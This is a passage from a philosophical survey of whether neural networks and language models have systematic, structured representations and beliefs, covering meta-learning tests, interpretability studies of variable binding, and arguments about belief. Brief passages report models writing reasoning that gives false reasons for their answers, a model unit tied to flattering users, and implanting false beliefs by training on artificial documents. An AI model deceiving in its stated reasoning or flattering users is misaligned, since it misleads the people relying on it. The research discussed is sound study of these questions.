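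Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed how many times "wif" repeats a disc. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving it as it is. Between two and eight, its accuracy fell as the number rose, and larger numbers had been rarer in training. When they trained a new network without any operations that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

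Lake and Baroni's own conclusion predicts the failure at nine. The failure at four is more damaging, because the network had practised with both smaller and larger numbers. The 25 strings the network never got right are the most damaging result, since they use only the words and operations of the original test.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues suggest that memory may explain some of the network's success. Lake and Baroni had checked their training on 200 further grammars. For 179 of these, the training had already included the same set of operations with different words and colours. The network's success with 26 new operations shows that it wasn't relying on memory alone. But on its worst grammar, it got only 41% of the answers right, partly because it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice".

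### Would perfect scores explain anything?

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even a network with perfect scores would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain systematicity and not just to produce systematic behaviour. Lake and Baroni show what their network does after training, but not what guarantees that it will answer "fep kiki gazzer" if it can answer "gazzer kiki fep".

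Lake and Baroni could reply that the training is the explanation. Networks with this training recombined words and networks without it did not, just as natural selection explains why animals have working hearts. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, provide evidence about which features of training matter. They trained ordinary networks on pairs of commands such as "run twice and jump". One verb never occurred in one half of the pair during training, and always occurred there in the test. Success depended on how varied the verbs in the other half had been, which they measured by *entropy*:

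H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the proportion of cases in which verb v occurs there. Eight equally common verbs give an entropy of 3, four give 2, and a single verb gives 0. The transformer was nearly always right at 3 but did poorly at 1, and neither more distinct examples nor a larger network made up for the lack of variety. If one verb nearly always fills a position, a network has little reason to represent the verb separately from the position.

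A network with a built-in rule that treats all verbs alike succeeded at every level of entropy, including 0. This fits Goodale and Mascarenhas's claim that symbol systems are systematic by default and that other systems need something extra. The results also show that experience can supply what those other systems need. A physicalist can accept this explanation, since a training history is a physical fact, but it makes systematicity depend on having the right history.

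The network's training history in Lake and Baroni's experiment was also unusual. A symbolic program generated all 100,000 grammars, and it had none of the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks to have. Fodor could therefore say that the network acquired its systematicity from symbols outside it. People encounter systematic languages too. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may get better at combining words through practice, though they don't think children practise on thousands of artificial grammars. Practice with language would explain less about infants and animals if Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right that both reason with structured representations without having learned a language.

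### People make mistakes too

People gave the wrong answer to almost a fifth of Lake and Baroni's test items. In another task, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven strings of invented words without seeing any examples. Seventeen answered with one disc for each word, put the discs in the same order as the words and used different colours for different words. These habits can help people learn a language, but they produce mistakes when a word stands for an operation.

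In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that networks trained on rule-governed tasks are likely to describe human thinking more accurately than purely symbolic models, because people follow rules imperfectly. They still find symbolic systems useful for describing the problems that minds must solve. Their claim is more cautious than the one in the *Nature* paper, since they acknowledge that people are still better than networks at combining familiar parts.

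Lake and Baroni's comparison of models gives this argument mixed support. They scored each model by adding the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to people's actual answers, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Test with examples | Guesses without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic rules with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Symbolic rules with human habits | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
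| Network | −358.1 | −693.1 |

A symbolic model with human habits added did as well as the network on the test of recombination. The network was much better at predicting people's guesses, but it had trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model had only three fixed habits. A further experiment by Lake and Baroni shows how much such training matters. People gave a new word a new meaning in 68% of cases, and did so less often when they had seen counterexamples. A network without training on this task gave the word a new meaning in 98% of cases. Another network, trained on the participants' own answers, did so in 69% of cases, which is close to the human rate.

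According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained on many tasks also resembled people in how it learned. It could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples, and it did better when similar trials were grouped than when they were mixed.

Large language models provide a different kind of evidence, because nobody designed their training to teach recombination. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) asked several of them to learn invented concepts like "wudsy" from labelled objects. For 34 of the concepts, the rule needed only words like "and", "or" and "not". For the other 78, it also needed words like "all" or "some". The table shows the models' accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

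| | "And", "or", "not" | With "all" or "some" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best models based on a language of thought. This weakens one of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' arguments for inner symbols. But a model can classify objects correctly without finding the rule. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rules, its final answer was equivalent to the correct rule for 15 of the 34 simpler concepts and for none of the other 78. For "not a circle", it said "triangle or rectangle", which picks out the same objects without using "not". People may also rely on such substitutes, but the original experimenters found people's descriptions of their rules too vague to tell.

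Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that people make mistakes, but distinguish an ability from its use on a particular occasion. This distinction doesn't help Lake and Baroni, because Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network that was trained without human errors. They strongly suspect that people would do better than the network on the new strings, but they didn't test any people. Giving people the same 100 strings would show whether they also fail completely on some combinations of newly learned words.

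## How language models join names to properties

Lake and Baroni's experiment and the tests that followed it measured networks' answers. Other researchers look inside language models as the models process a text. They find activity that seems to represent part of what the text says, change it, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

A transformer divides a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with two steps. The first, called *attention*, lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions (only earlier ones, in most models that generate text). The second processes each vector by itself. Both steps add their results to the existing vector at each position, and this running total is called the *residual stream*. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*,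 points out that everything else in the network is set during training, so whatever the network represents about the text it is processing must be in the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy; Ann lives in France". If it had only a set of four vectors, one for each person and country, it would have the same set for "Greg lives in France; Ann lives in Italy" and could not tell where Ann lives. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this objection to networks that represent a sentence as a set of features. To tell where Ann lives, the model has to bind Ann to France.

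### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with abstract labels, which they called *binding IDs*. In a simplified version, the model adds one label, b₁, to its vectors for Greg and Italy, and another, b₂, to its vectors for Ann and France:

Greg + b₁, Italy + b₁, Ann + b₂, France + b₂.

When someone asks where Ann lives, the model finds the label on Ann and retrieves the country with the same label.

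In one test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the vectors for Italy and France, so that each took the other's place in the text. The model still put Greg in Italy, as it should if each label moves with its vector. They also swapped the labels while leaving the countries in place. If France now carries b₁ and Italy b₂, the model should answer that Ann lives in Italy. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) report in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* that Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of two families, and could transfer the labels from one task to another.

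Smolensky multiplied vectors for names by vectors for roles so that he could add the products into one vector for the whole sentence and still keep track of who did what. A transformer can add labels instead of multiplying by them, because it keeps a separate vector at each position.

In 2024 Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used this discovery to build *propositional probes*. An ordinary probe might detect that a text mentions Ann or France, but a propositional probe also uses the binding information at the two words to produce a proposition such as LivesIn(Ann, France). That year, Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui reported that the labels encode the order in which a text introduces things, so b₂ amounts to "second".

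### Position, name and pointer

Most of this early evidence came from texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to twenty. They gave a model two texts that differ in carefully chosen ways:

- first text: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- second text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

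While the model was reading the first text, the researchers replaced the vector at the text's last position with the corresponding vector from the second text. The model's new answer depends on what information the copied vector carries.

| What the copied vector carries | Answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| A position: the second pair | jam |
| A name: the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself | pie |
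| Nothing relevant | tea |

They found all three mechanisms. With twenty pairs, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one model's answers. The other two mechanisms partly made up for this, and many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the right position. The pointer is necessary because information flows only forwards. The model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a trace of tea in Tim's vector, because it computed that vector before it reached "tea".

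Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. A simple formula combining the three mechanisms agreed 95% with the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. The result makes binding look less like a single operation of the kind Fodor had in mind, because a model can use different mechanisms to answer the same question about Ann depending on how far down the list she is.

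Models that process both images and text also use order when they process images. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the information about order to the part of the system that processes the image, before the language model receives it.

### A grid of people and relations

In the examples so far, each text has one relation, living in or loving, so a model never has to keep track of which relation holds. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts with several. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. We can arrange these facts in a grid:

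| | First relation (comes from) | Second relation (lives in) |
|---|---|---|
| First person (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues trained a probe to predict both numbers, the person's and the relation's, from a model's vector for each city. In two models with 8 billion weights, two to five directions in the vectors were enough to predict them, and the cities formed a grid when plotted along the two most important directions.

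To find out whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" To answer, the model has to work out that "Perm" indicates the second relation and "Jose" the second person. When the researchers shifted the relation number by one, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose. Shifting the person number had the corresponding effect. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions made the models much less accurate, but disturbing them by the same amount in random directions made little difference.

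The grid kept its overall shape when Dai and colleagues left out some facts or changed the order of later ones, so it reflects more than word order. In texts about jobs, two of a person's jobs had more similar places in the grid if the person's relations to them had similar meanings, as when someone hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. But a probe trained on one subject, such as cities, often did poorly on another until the researchers corrected for a systematic shift between the two subjects. Their method identified the right person in 94% of cases when the texts paired a woman with the job of CEO and a man with that of nurse, and in 95% when the jobs were swapped. Both results were better than those of the propositional probes of 2024.

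All these texts were artificial. Dai and colleagues did not study how a model assigns the numbers or what happens when something changes roles partway through a text.

### Removing a hat from the wrong box

Facts can also change in the course of a text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and instructions to add, remove or move objects, then asked what one box contained. A person might update a mental picture after each instruction. To test whether a model did, they trained probes to read the location of every object from its final vector. With CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights, the probes were right less than 30% of the time about objects that the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box named in the question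 were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only after the question appears.

The model's method of removing objects was cruder still. When it read "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marked the jar as removed, which made it less likely to mention the jar in any answer. It also held information at the box number about which object had left which box, but erasing that information had no effect on the answer. In the standard test, no two boxes contain the same kind of object, so a model can ignore the box and still answer correctly. Tang and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on three kinds of text, and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object.

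| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then to put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Errors on the second instruction are better evidence of real confusion, because that instruction is clear, whereas the first is odd and a person might also be unsure how to take it. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in about three-quarters of these cases.

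### Learning to follow a variable

Nobody designed these models to have binding IDs, grids or removal marks, so they must have acquired them in training. Wu and colleagues studied how this happens by training a transformer to read short programs such as

a = 4
m = 7
c = a
f = c
f?

The answer is 4, because f gets its value from c, and c gets its value from a. The actual programs had sixteen assignments and a question. The answer was up to four steps away, and other chains of assignments were there as distractions.

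The network, which had 37.8 million weights, learned in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Then it often gave the number on the first or second line. This shortcut raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

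To see how the model did this, Wu and colleagues replaced some of its activity with its activity on a copy of the program that started from a different number. In programs that the shortcut could not solve, the number generally moved along the chain from one variable to the next through successive layers. They also identified 10 directions in the model's vectors that carried numbers and 26 that carried variable names. Exchanging only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and exchanging only the name directions did so in 87%.

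The network reached 99.9% accuracy using two methods, and only the interventions revealed that there were two. When the answer was on the first line, it continued to copy the number directly from that line. It followed the chain mainly when this shortcut would fail.

### Swapping an item's role

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, one network learned from one set of data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied both the data and the design of the network. Their networks saw three items in one of two patterns, followed by the first two items of a new example, and had to complete it:

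- ABA: cat dog cat, sun map … **sun**
- ABB: cat dog dog, sun map … **map**

The items were arbitrary tokens chosen anew for each prompt, so a network could not normally rely on the identity of a particular token. The third item determines the pattern, playing the role of A in ABA and the role of B in ABB.

Li and Webb averaged a network's vectors at the third position over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and did the same with ABB prompts to get e_B. The two sets of prompts used the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects the pattern rather than the words. They then took a new ABA prompt and changed its vector z at the third position, in every layer at once:

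z becomes z − e_A + e_B.

The prompt still reads "cat dog cat". If the network represents the third item's role separately from the item, it should now treat "cat" as a B and answer "map". Li and Webb called the proportion of prompts on which this happened the *flip rate*.

| What they varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: almost 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
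| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | all of them: almost 0% | none of them: 98% |

The networks in the first row, trained on 200 examples, gave the most striking result. They learned those examples but failed on new ones, so it is no surprise that they had no general representation of roles. A network trained on 100 different tokens and two patterns is more informative because it solved new prompts. Yet when its accuracy first reached 95%, the swap changed its answer only 5% of the time. Li and Webb think it was relying on statistics about individual tokens. When they continued training long after the network had mastered the task, the swap changed its answer much more often.

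The last row covers networks that could have learned which tokens were As and which were Bs. They did almost perfectly on ordinary prompts even when every token had a fixed role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with few tokens failed, but those with many still succeeded. The flip rates in this row come from prompts with reversed roles, so they don't show what the swap would have done on ordinary prompts.

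Size also mattered, and unexpectedly, the smaller network had the higher flip rate. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first mastered the task. A 2-layer network with less than a hundredth as many weights took longer to master the task, but had a flip rate of 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and had to learn the general one.

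### Must the architecture guarantee constituents?

Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that might help it handle roles. In one version, each position had its own weights for the step that processes each vector separately. Another version used one set of weights for three jobs in attention that normally have separate sets. The flip rate was 100% in both. A third version, which computed attention differently, reached about 90%. Finally, they trained a network without attention, a *multilayer perceptron*, which receives the vectors for all the tokens as one long list and passes it through a few layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as the transformer to master the task.

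They found much the same with a binding task, in which a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and should answer "tall". Swapping the labels for the first and second pairs always changed the answer in both the transformer and the perceptron. When each token appeared only as a name or only as a property during training, the swap changed the transformer's answer only 44% of the time.

Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that explaining systematicity requires an architecture with built-in constituents. These networks are evidence against the requirement that the constituents be built in. No designer put roles or binding labels into them, and the perceptron has nothing that looks like a slot for a symbol. As Wu and colleagues note, a defender of symbols can reply that a network that learns to bind variables has merely come to implement a symbol system. That may be right, but the network would still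 have learned its constituents, and very different architectures can learn them.

The other part of the claim is that nothing guarantees systematicity without such an architecture. Li and Webb's results support this. The same transformer acquired roles from some data but not from other data, and it could master the ordinary task before it acquired them. Whether it acquired roles depended on whether the data left an easier solution available, which fits Wold and colleagues' finding about the variety of verbs. A physicalist can explain a network's systematicity by its architecture and training together, but a complete explanation must also include the source of such varied data. In these experiments, a program generated the data by combining tokens according to a rule.

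There is also some doubt about what the swap changes. In this task, the third item is an A whenever the pattern is ABA and a B whenever it is ABB, so a network that represented only "use the first pattern" or "use the second pattern" would respond to the swap in the same way as one that represented the item's role. Li and Webb have further evidence for the transformer, because some of its attention mechanisms attend from the third item to the earlier one that matches it, which is how one would find out the third item's role. They have no comparable account of the perceptron and say it is an open question how it implements the mechanism. Other researchers had found one mechanism in large language models for working out a pattern and others for applying it, and the transformer reproduced only the first.

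### Which parts do the interventions find?

Evans and Davies looked for a single state that contributes to a speaker's understanding of many sentences, so that one change to it corrects the speaker's understanding of all of them. Li and Webb's role vectors do well on this test, because adding a single difference between two averages changed the answer for hundreds of prompts with new tokens. Similarly, one attention mechanism in Wu and colleagues' network handled both the second and third steps of a chain.

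In other results, the parts of the model's representation don't match the parts of the sentence. "Remove the hat from Box 0" has both the hat and the box as constituents, but the common cause of CodeLlama's later answers was a mark on the hat alone. The test therefore indicates that the model had represented something closer to "the hat is gone". In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' long lists, the cause varied with position, which raises Wright's question of whether several overlapping states should count as one.

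A binding ID shows which items belong together, as word order does in a sentence. It isn't a constituent of what the sentence says. Nothing in the content of "Ann lives in France" corresponds to the label "second", and the label would have the same function if "Ann" referred to someone else.

Most of the experiments also don't test how the model represents the sentence's verb. If a text uses only "lives in", the results cannot show whether the model's representation has a separate part for living somewhere. Dai and colleagues varied the relation, but the number they manipulated mostly reflects when the text introduced an item. In most of these tasks, people and places also never swap roles, as Ann and Bill do in "Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann". Li and Webb's binding task comes closer to this because, when tokens had no fixed roles, any token could serve as either a name or a property.

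Binding doesn't determine what attitude a model has to a content, or even whether the model accepts or denies that content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

### Two denials

In *Do Transformers use variable binding?*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2022) held that transformers don't. They withdrew one version and posted another in March 2023, before any of the interventions described here. Those interventions are strong evidence that some transformers bind variables, at least in simple tasks.

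Klein's objection is harder to answer with the same evidence, because it concerns the *format* of a representation, meaning what a system can do with it and what stays the same when it does so. A set has members in no order, a list has one order, and an array or a graph has more structure than a list, for instance because its items can be ordered in more than one way. Klein argues that human language requires formats like arrays and graphs, and that a transformer's running vectors support lists at best. He does not rely on the complaint that language models only predict the next word. His argument is about the simplest models, with examples from the first GPT. When he archived the draft in August 2025, he wrote that he was not entirely happy with it but stood by the general argument.

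Klein would not accept a probe as a refutation, because a representation can carry information about a structure without having that structure. A picture of a graph shows how its points are connected, but a computer can't add a point to the picture as it could to a graph. The interventions are better evidence. Dai and colleagues could move along either dimension of their grid with the expected effect, and a grid that a model uses in this way looks like an array. Klein could reply that both dimensions depend largely on the order in which things appear in the text, and that Tang and colleagues' models kept no up-to-date record of which object was in which box. None of these experiments used a sentence such as "Dora believes that Ann lives in France", which would be a harder test because a model would have to bind Dora to a content that has its own bindings.

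## Whether AI systems have beliefs

Suppose a researcher could tell from a language model's activity whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The researcher would know the content the model represents, but not its attitude to that content, if it has attitudes at all. Chalmers points out that a model that represents a war might believe that one has broken out, have the goal of starting one, or only suppose that there is one to work out what would follow.

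### Thought logging

Chalmers uses the name *propositional interpretability* for explaining AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. Its long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a second system takes the facts about an AI system's computations, and about its surroundings where they matter, and lists the system's attitudes as they change. Part of a log might read:

- Judgement (credence 0.9): Ann saw Bill.
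- Goal: Carl finds out who saw Bill.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): If I tell Carl that Ann saw Bill, he will find out who saw Bill.
- Action: I tell Carl that Ann saw Bill.

A complete log of a system's beliefs may be impossible, because a system that believes that Ann saw Bill arguably also believes that either Ann saw Bill or Emil is a spy, and so on without end. One solution is to log only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time. *Dispositional* attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France, are usually inactive. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's occurrent attitudes are in its activity and its dispositional ones are in its weights.

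Lewis described a similar task in 1974. Given all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, we have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis didn't think anyone could do this in practice, because nobody has all the facts about Karl's brain. Researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a language model, but they lack a complete theory of how such facts determine content. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to a state's causes, its effects, or both. Fodor's account of HORSE relies on causes, and theories of conceptual role rely mostly on effects.

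Chalmers suggests starting with *generalised* propositional attitudes to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. But because such a simple system can have them, they are weak evidence of structured content. A thermostat can work with one state for each temperature, and those states need not share any parts.

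### What current methods detect

Probes can find simple propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activity whether, for example, there was a black tile on a certain square. When they changed the activity to indicate a white tile instead, the network's moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the activity was about the board. But a standard probe detects only a proposition that researchers chose in advance, and they must know when it is true to train the probe. The propositional probes described in the previous section can combine parts, though only for a few kinds of fact. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

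A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that converts a model's activity into a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied one with 34 million units to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself supplied the interpretations. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

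A log of active concepts, like Russell's list of Ann, seeing and Bill, couldn't be true or false. Some units may stand for whole propositions, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own unit. A unit may also mark a tendency rather than a concept. Chalmers's example is a unit that is active when the model flatters its user, which the model could do without having the concept of flattery.

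*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that puts a model's activity into words. Its developers added vectors for 58 concepts to the activity of a small Llama model, and the decoder named the relevant concept much more often than the model did. The test used single concepts, so it doesn't show whether the decoder can distinguish "Ann saw Bill" from "Bill saw Ann".

The reasoning that some models write before they answer can be a poor guide to what produces their answers, even though it seems to be a log of their thoughts in complete sentences. Chalmers cites experiments from 2023 in which models often gave false reasons for their answers, and he expects such reasoning to leave out a great deal.

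### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers can also try to change a belief and see what else changes. Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, which Budding cites as evidence of tacit knowledge, began by finding where the model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower:

1. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its activity as it produced "Paris".
2. They ran it again with the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer produced "Paris".
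3. They restored parts of the original activity to find out which ones brought "Paris" back.

Part of a middle layer was important to the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is. The researchers altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome". It also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if it now believed the tower was there.

But according to Chalmers, later tests found that the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person asked to name a tower in Rome might also fail to think of the Eiffel Tower, so one omission proves little. Still, if the edit had produced a record with separate parts for the tower, Rome and the relation of being in, a general procedure could have used that record to answer both where the tower is and which tower is in Rome. The edit seems instead to have created a link from the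 tower to Rome but not from Rome to the tower. It also seems to have affected words more than concepts, since such models handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

These experiments date from 2022, and there are now better ways to implant a belief. Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply a model believes an implanted fact by whether

- the model uses the fact in related contexts, including estimates several logical steps away,
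- the fact survives when the model examines its own answers or someone challenges them, and
- the model represents the fact internally in the way it represents genuine knowledge.

Direct edits and simple prompts did badly at implanting facts. Training a model on artificial documents consistent with the fact often worked, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The Rome result may therefore reflect only a crude method of editing, which makes it poor evidence that language models cannot have beliefs. The failure to implant facts that contradict basic knowledge doesn't count against belief either, because on Davidson's view it would be hard to ascribe to anyone a belief that conflicted with nearly everything else they believed. But Slocum and colleagues compared implanted facts with what the model already seemed to know, so a critic who denies that models have ordinary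 beliefs can also deny that they have implanted ones.

### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, that passes on what people have written. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him only because the biographer did, so it has derived intentionality, in the terms of the first section. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) defends Gopnik's view and then raises a problem for it.

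Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences can also have derived meaning. Suppose a program copies words at random from a library and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word has a meaning, but the sequence as a whole does not, because the words came together only by luck. If a program instead takes the same sentence from something a person wrote and replaces "Shakespeare" with "Barack Obama", the result is false but meaningful, because it inherits its form from the original sentence. Language models reliably turn intelligible text into further intelligible text, and Lederman and Mahowald think this is enough for the models' sentences to inherit meaning in a similar way.

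Lederman and Mahowald's problem concerns new names. They told GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so the model couldn't have inherited the name's reference from the training data. They also proposed, but didn't test, a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. They expected models to succeed at it.

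They consider whether the reference might come from people in some other way:

| Possible source | Their doubt |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | Models without such training could probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes |
| The user | A random process could happen to produce the same prompt |
| The reader | A reader could understand words that the wind had written in sand, but those words mean nothing |

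They think the appeal to readers is the most promising reply. Their own suggestion relies on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains its answer and predicts what it would say if asked where Marion was born. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become more confident that language models have beliefs.

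This conclusion is modest, and the example provides some evidence of recombination, since the model used a new name consistently in several sentences. But a simpler explanation is that the model retrieved facts about Robespierre and wrote another name wherever his would go. That would be a systematic use of a constituent, though it might not require an intention. Interpretationism also has trouble with Block's conversation machine, because attributing beliefs to the machine would let us predict its replies as accurately as we predict a person's.

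Other defenders look for representations inside the model. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models plausibly have mental representations on several leading theories, but found it inconclusive whether these amount to beliefs and desires. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations drive some of what language models do, and that memorisation and table look-up can't explain all of it. Yetman holds that an internal state R represents a feature z if

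- R carries information about z,
- the system can exploit this information,
- exploiting it enables the system to behave reliably in ways related to z, and
- R plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The information that R carries is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H is entropy, the measure that Wold and colleagues applied to verbs. Suppose Ann is as likely as not to have seen Bill, so H(z) is 1 bit. If a state indicates correctly whether she did 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the state carries about 0.53 bits of information. The other conditions exclude information that does no work. A map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had, but it doesn't represent them to someone who uses it only to find a street.

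Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs. The representations need not have constituents, because one unstructured state could meet all four conditions for representing whether Ann saw Bill.

### The argument from rationality

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that ChatGPT doesn't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out their argument as follows:

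1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

To defend the second premise, Stoljar and Zhang argue that a model's evidence would consist of beliefs about statistical patterns in English text. Such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world, so a model that drew those conclusions would be reasoning badly all the time. For the first premise, they argue that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, we should conclude that it wasn't a thinker.

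Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise because an incorrect inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. The objection is right about ordinary mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a system that gets nothing right. Davidson would agree with them that we'd have no grounds for ascribing particular beliefs to such a system.

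The second premise is easier to doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system works from what its training rewards (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). Natural selection favours creatures that reproduce, but tracking the truth can help them do so, and it may also help a model predict text. The Othello network suggests that training on sequences of moves can produce states about the board.

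### Inference by constituent structure

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. To explain what association lacks, they discuss several theories of inference, including one by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. On that theory, a thinker infers one thought from another when

- both thoughts have a language-like structure,
- the thinker has a built-in rule that applies to the thoughts because of how their constituents are arranged, and
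- nothing else is responsible for the step.

Suppose Dora believes that Ann saw Bill, and that if Ann saw Bill, Carl left. She infers that Carl left, using the rule "from P and 'if P, then Q', conclude Q", which works the same way for any P and Q. Fodor's copying machine meets similar conditions. The rule "from Q and 'if P, then Q', conclude P" is just as formal, so a mind with that rule built in would make inferences, but bad ones. A thinker can also have a rule built in but often fail to follow it because of tiredness or limited memory.

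Emil might instead pass from "Ann saw Bill" to "Carl left" only because the two thoughts have often occurred together. Both thoughts have constituents, but their structure doesn't explain why he moves from one to the other. The binding experiments alone therefore can't show that a model infers. Researchers also need to show that the structure they found controls what the model does next, as Wu and colleagues did when they swapped numbers or variable names and the answer changed as predicted.

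Gottlieb and colleagues propose to distinguish inference from association by what can change each. Someone who vomits after eating a certain fish may feel sick at its smell even after learning that the fish was not to blame. Reasons don't remove the association, but it may fade if the smell keeps occurring without the sickness (*extinction*) or if the person comes to connect the smell with something pleasant (*counterconditioning*). Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a step in thought is probably associative if only these methods can change it directly. They then classify the ways people change language models.

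| Method | Classification |
|---|---|
| Further training on text | Extinction: a model that has learned to write "furiously" after "sleep" stops when it meets many texts in which another word follows |
| Training on people's ratings | Counterconditioning: low ratings discourage a rude reply |
| Changing a setting, such as how randomly the model picks words | Not a direct change to any particular step |
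| Chatting | Not a change by means of reasons |

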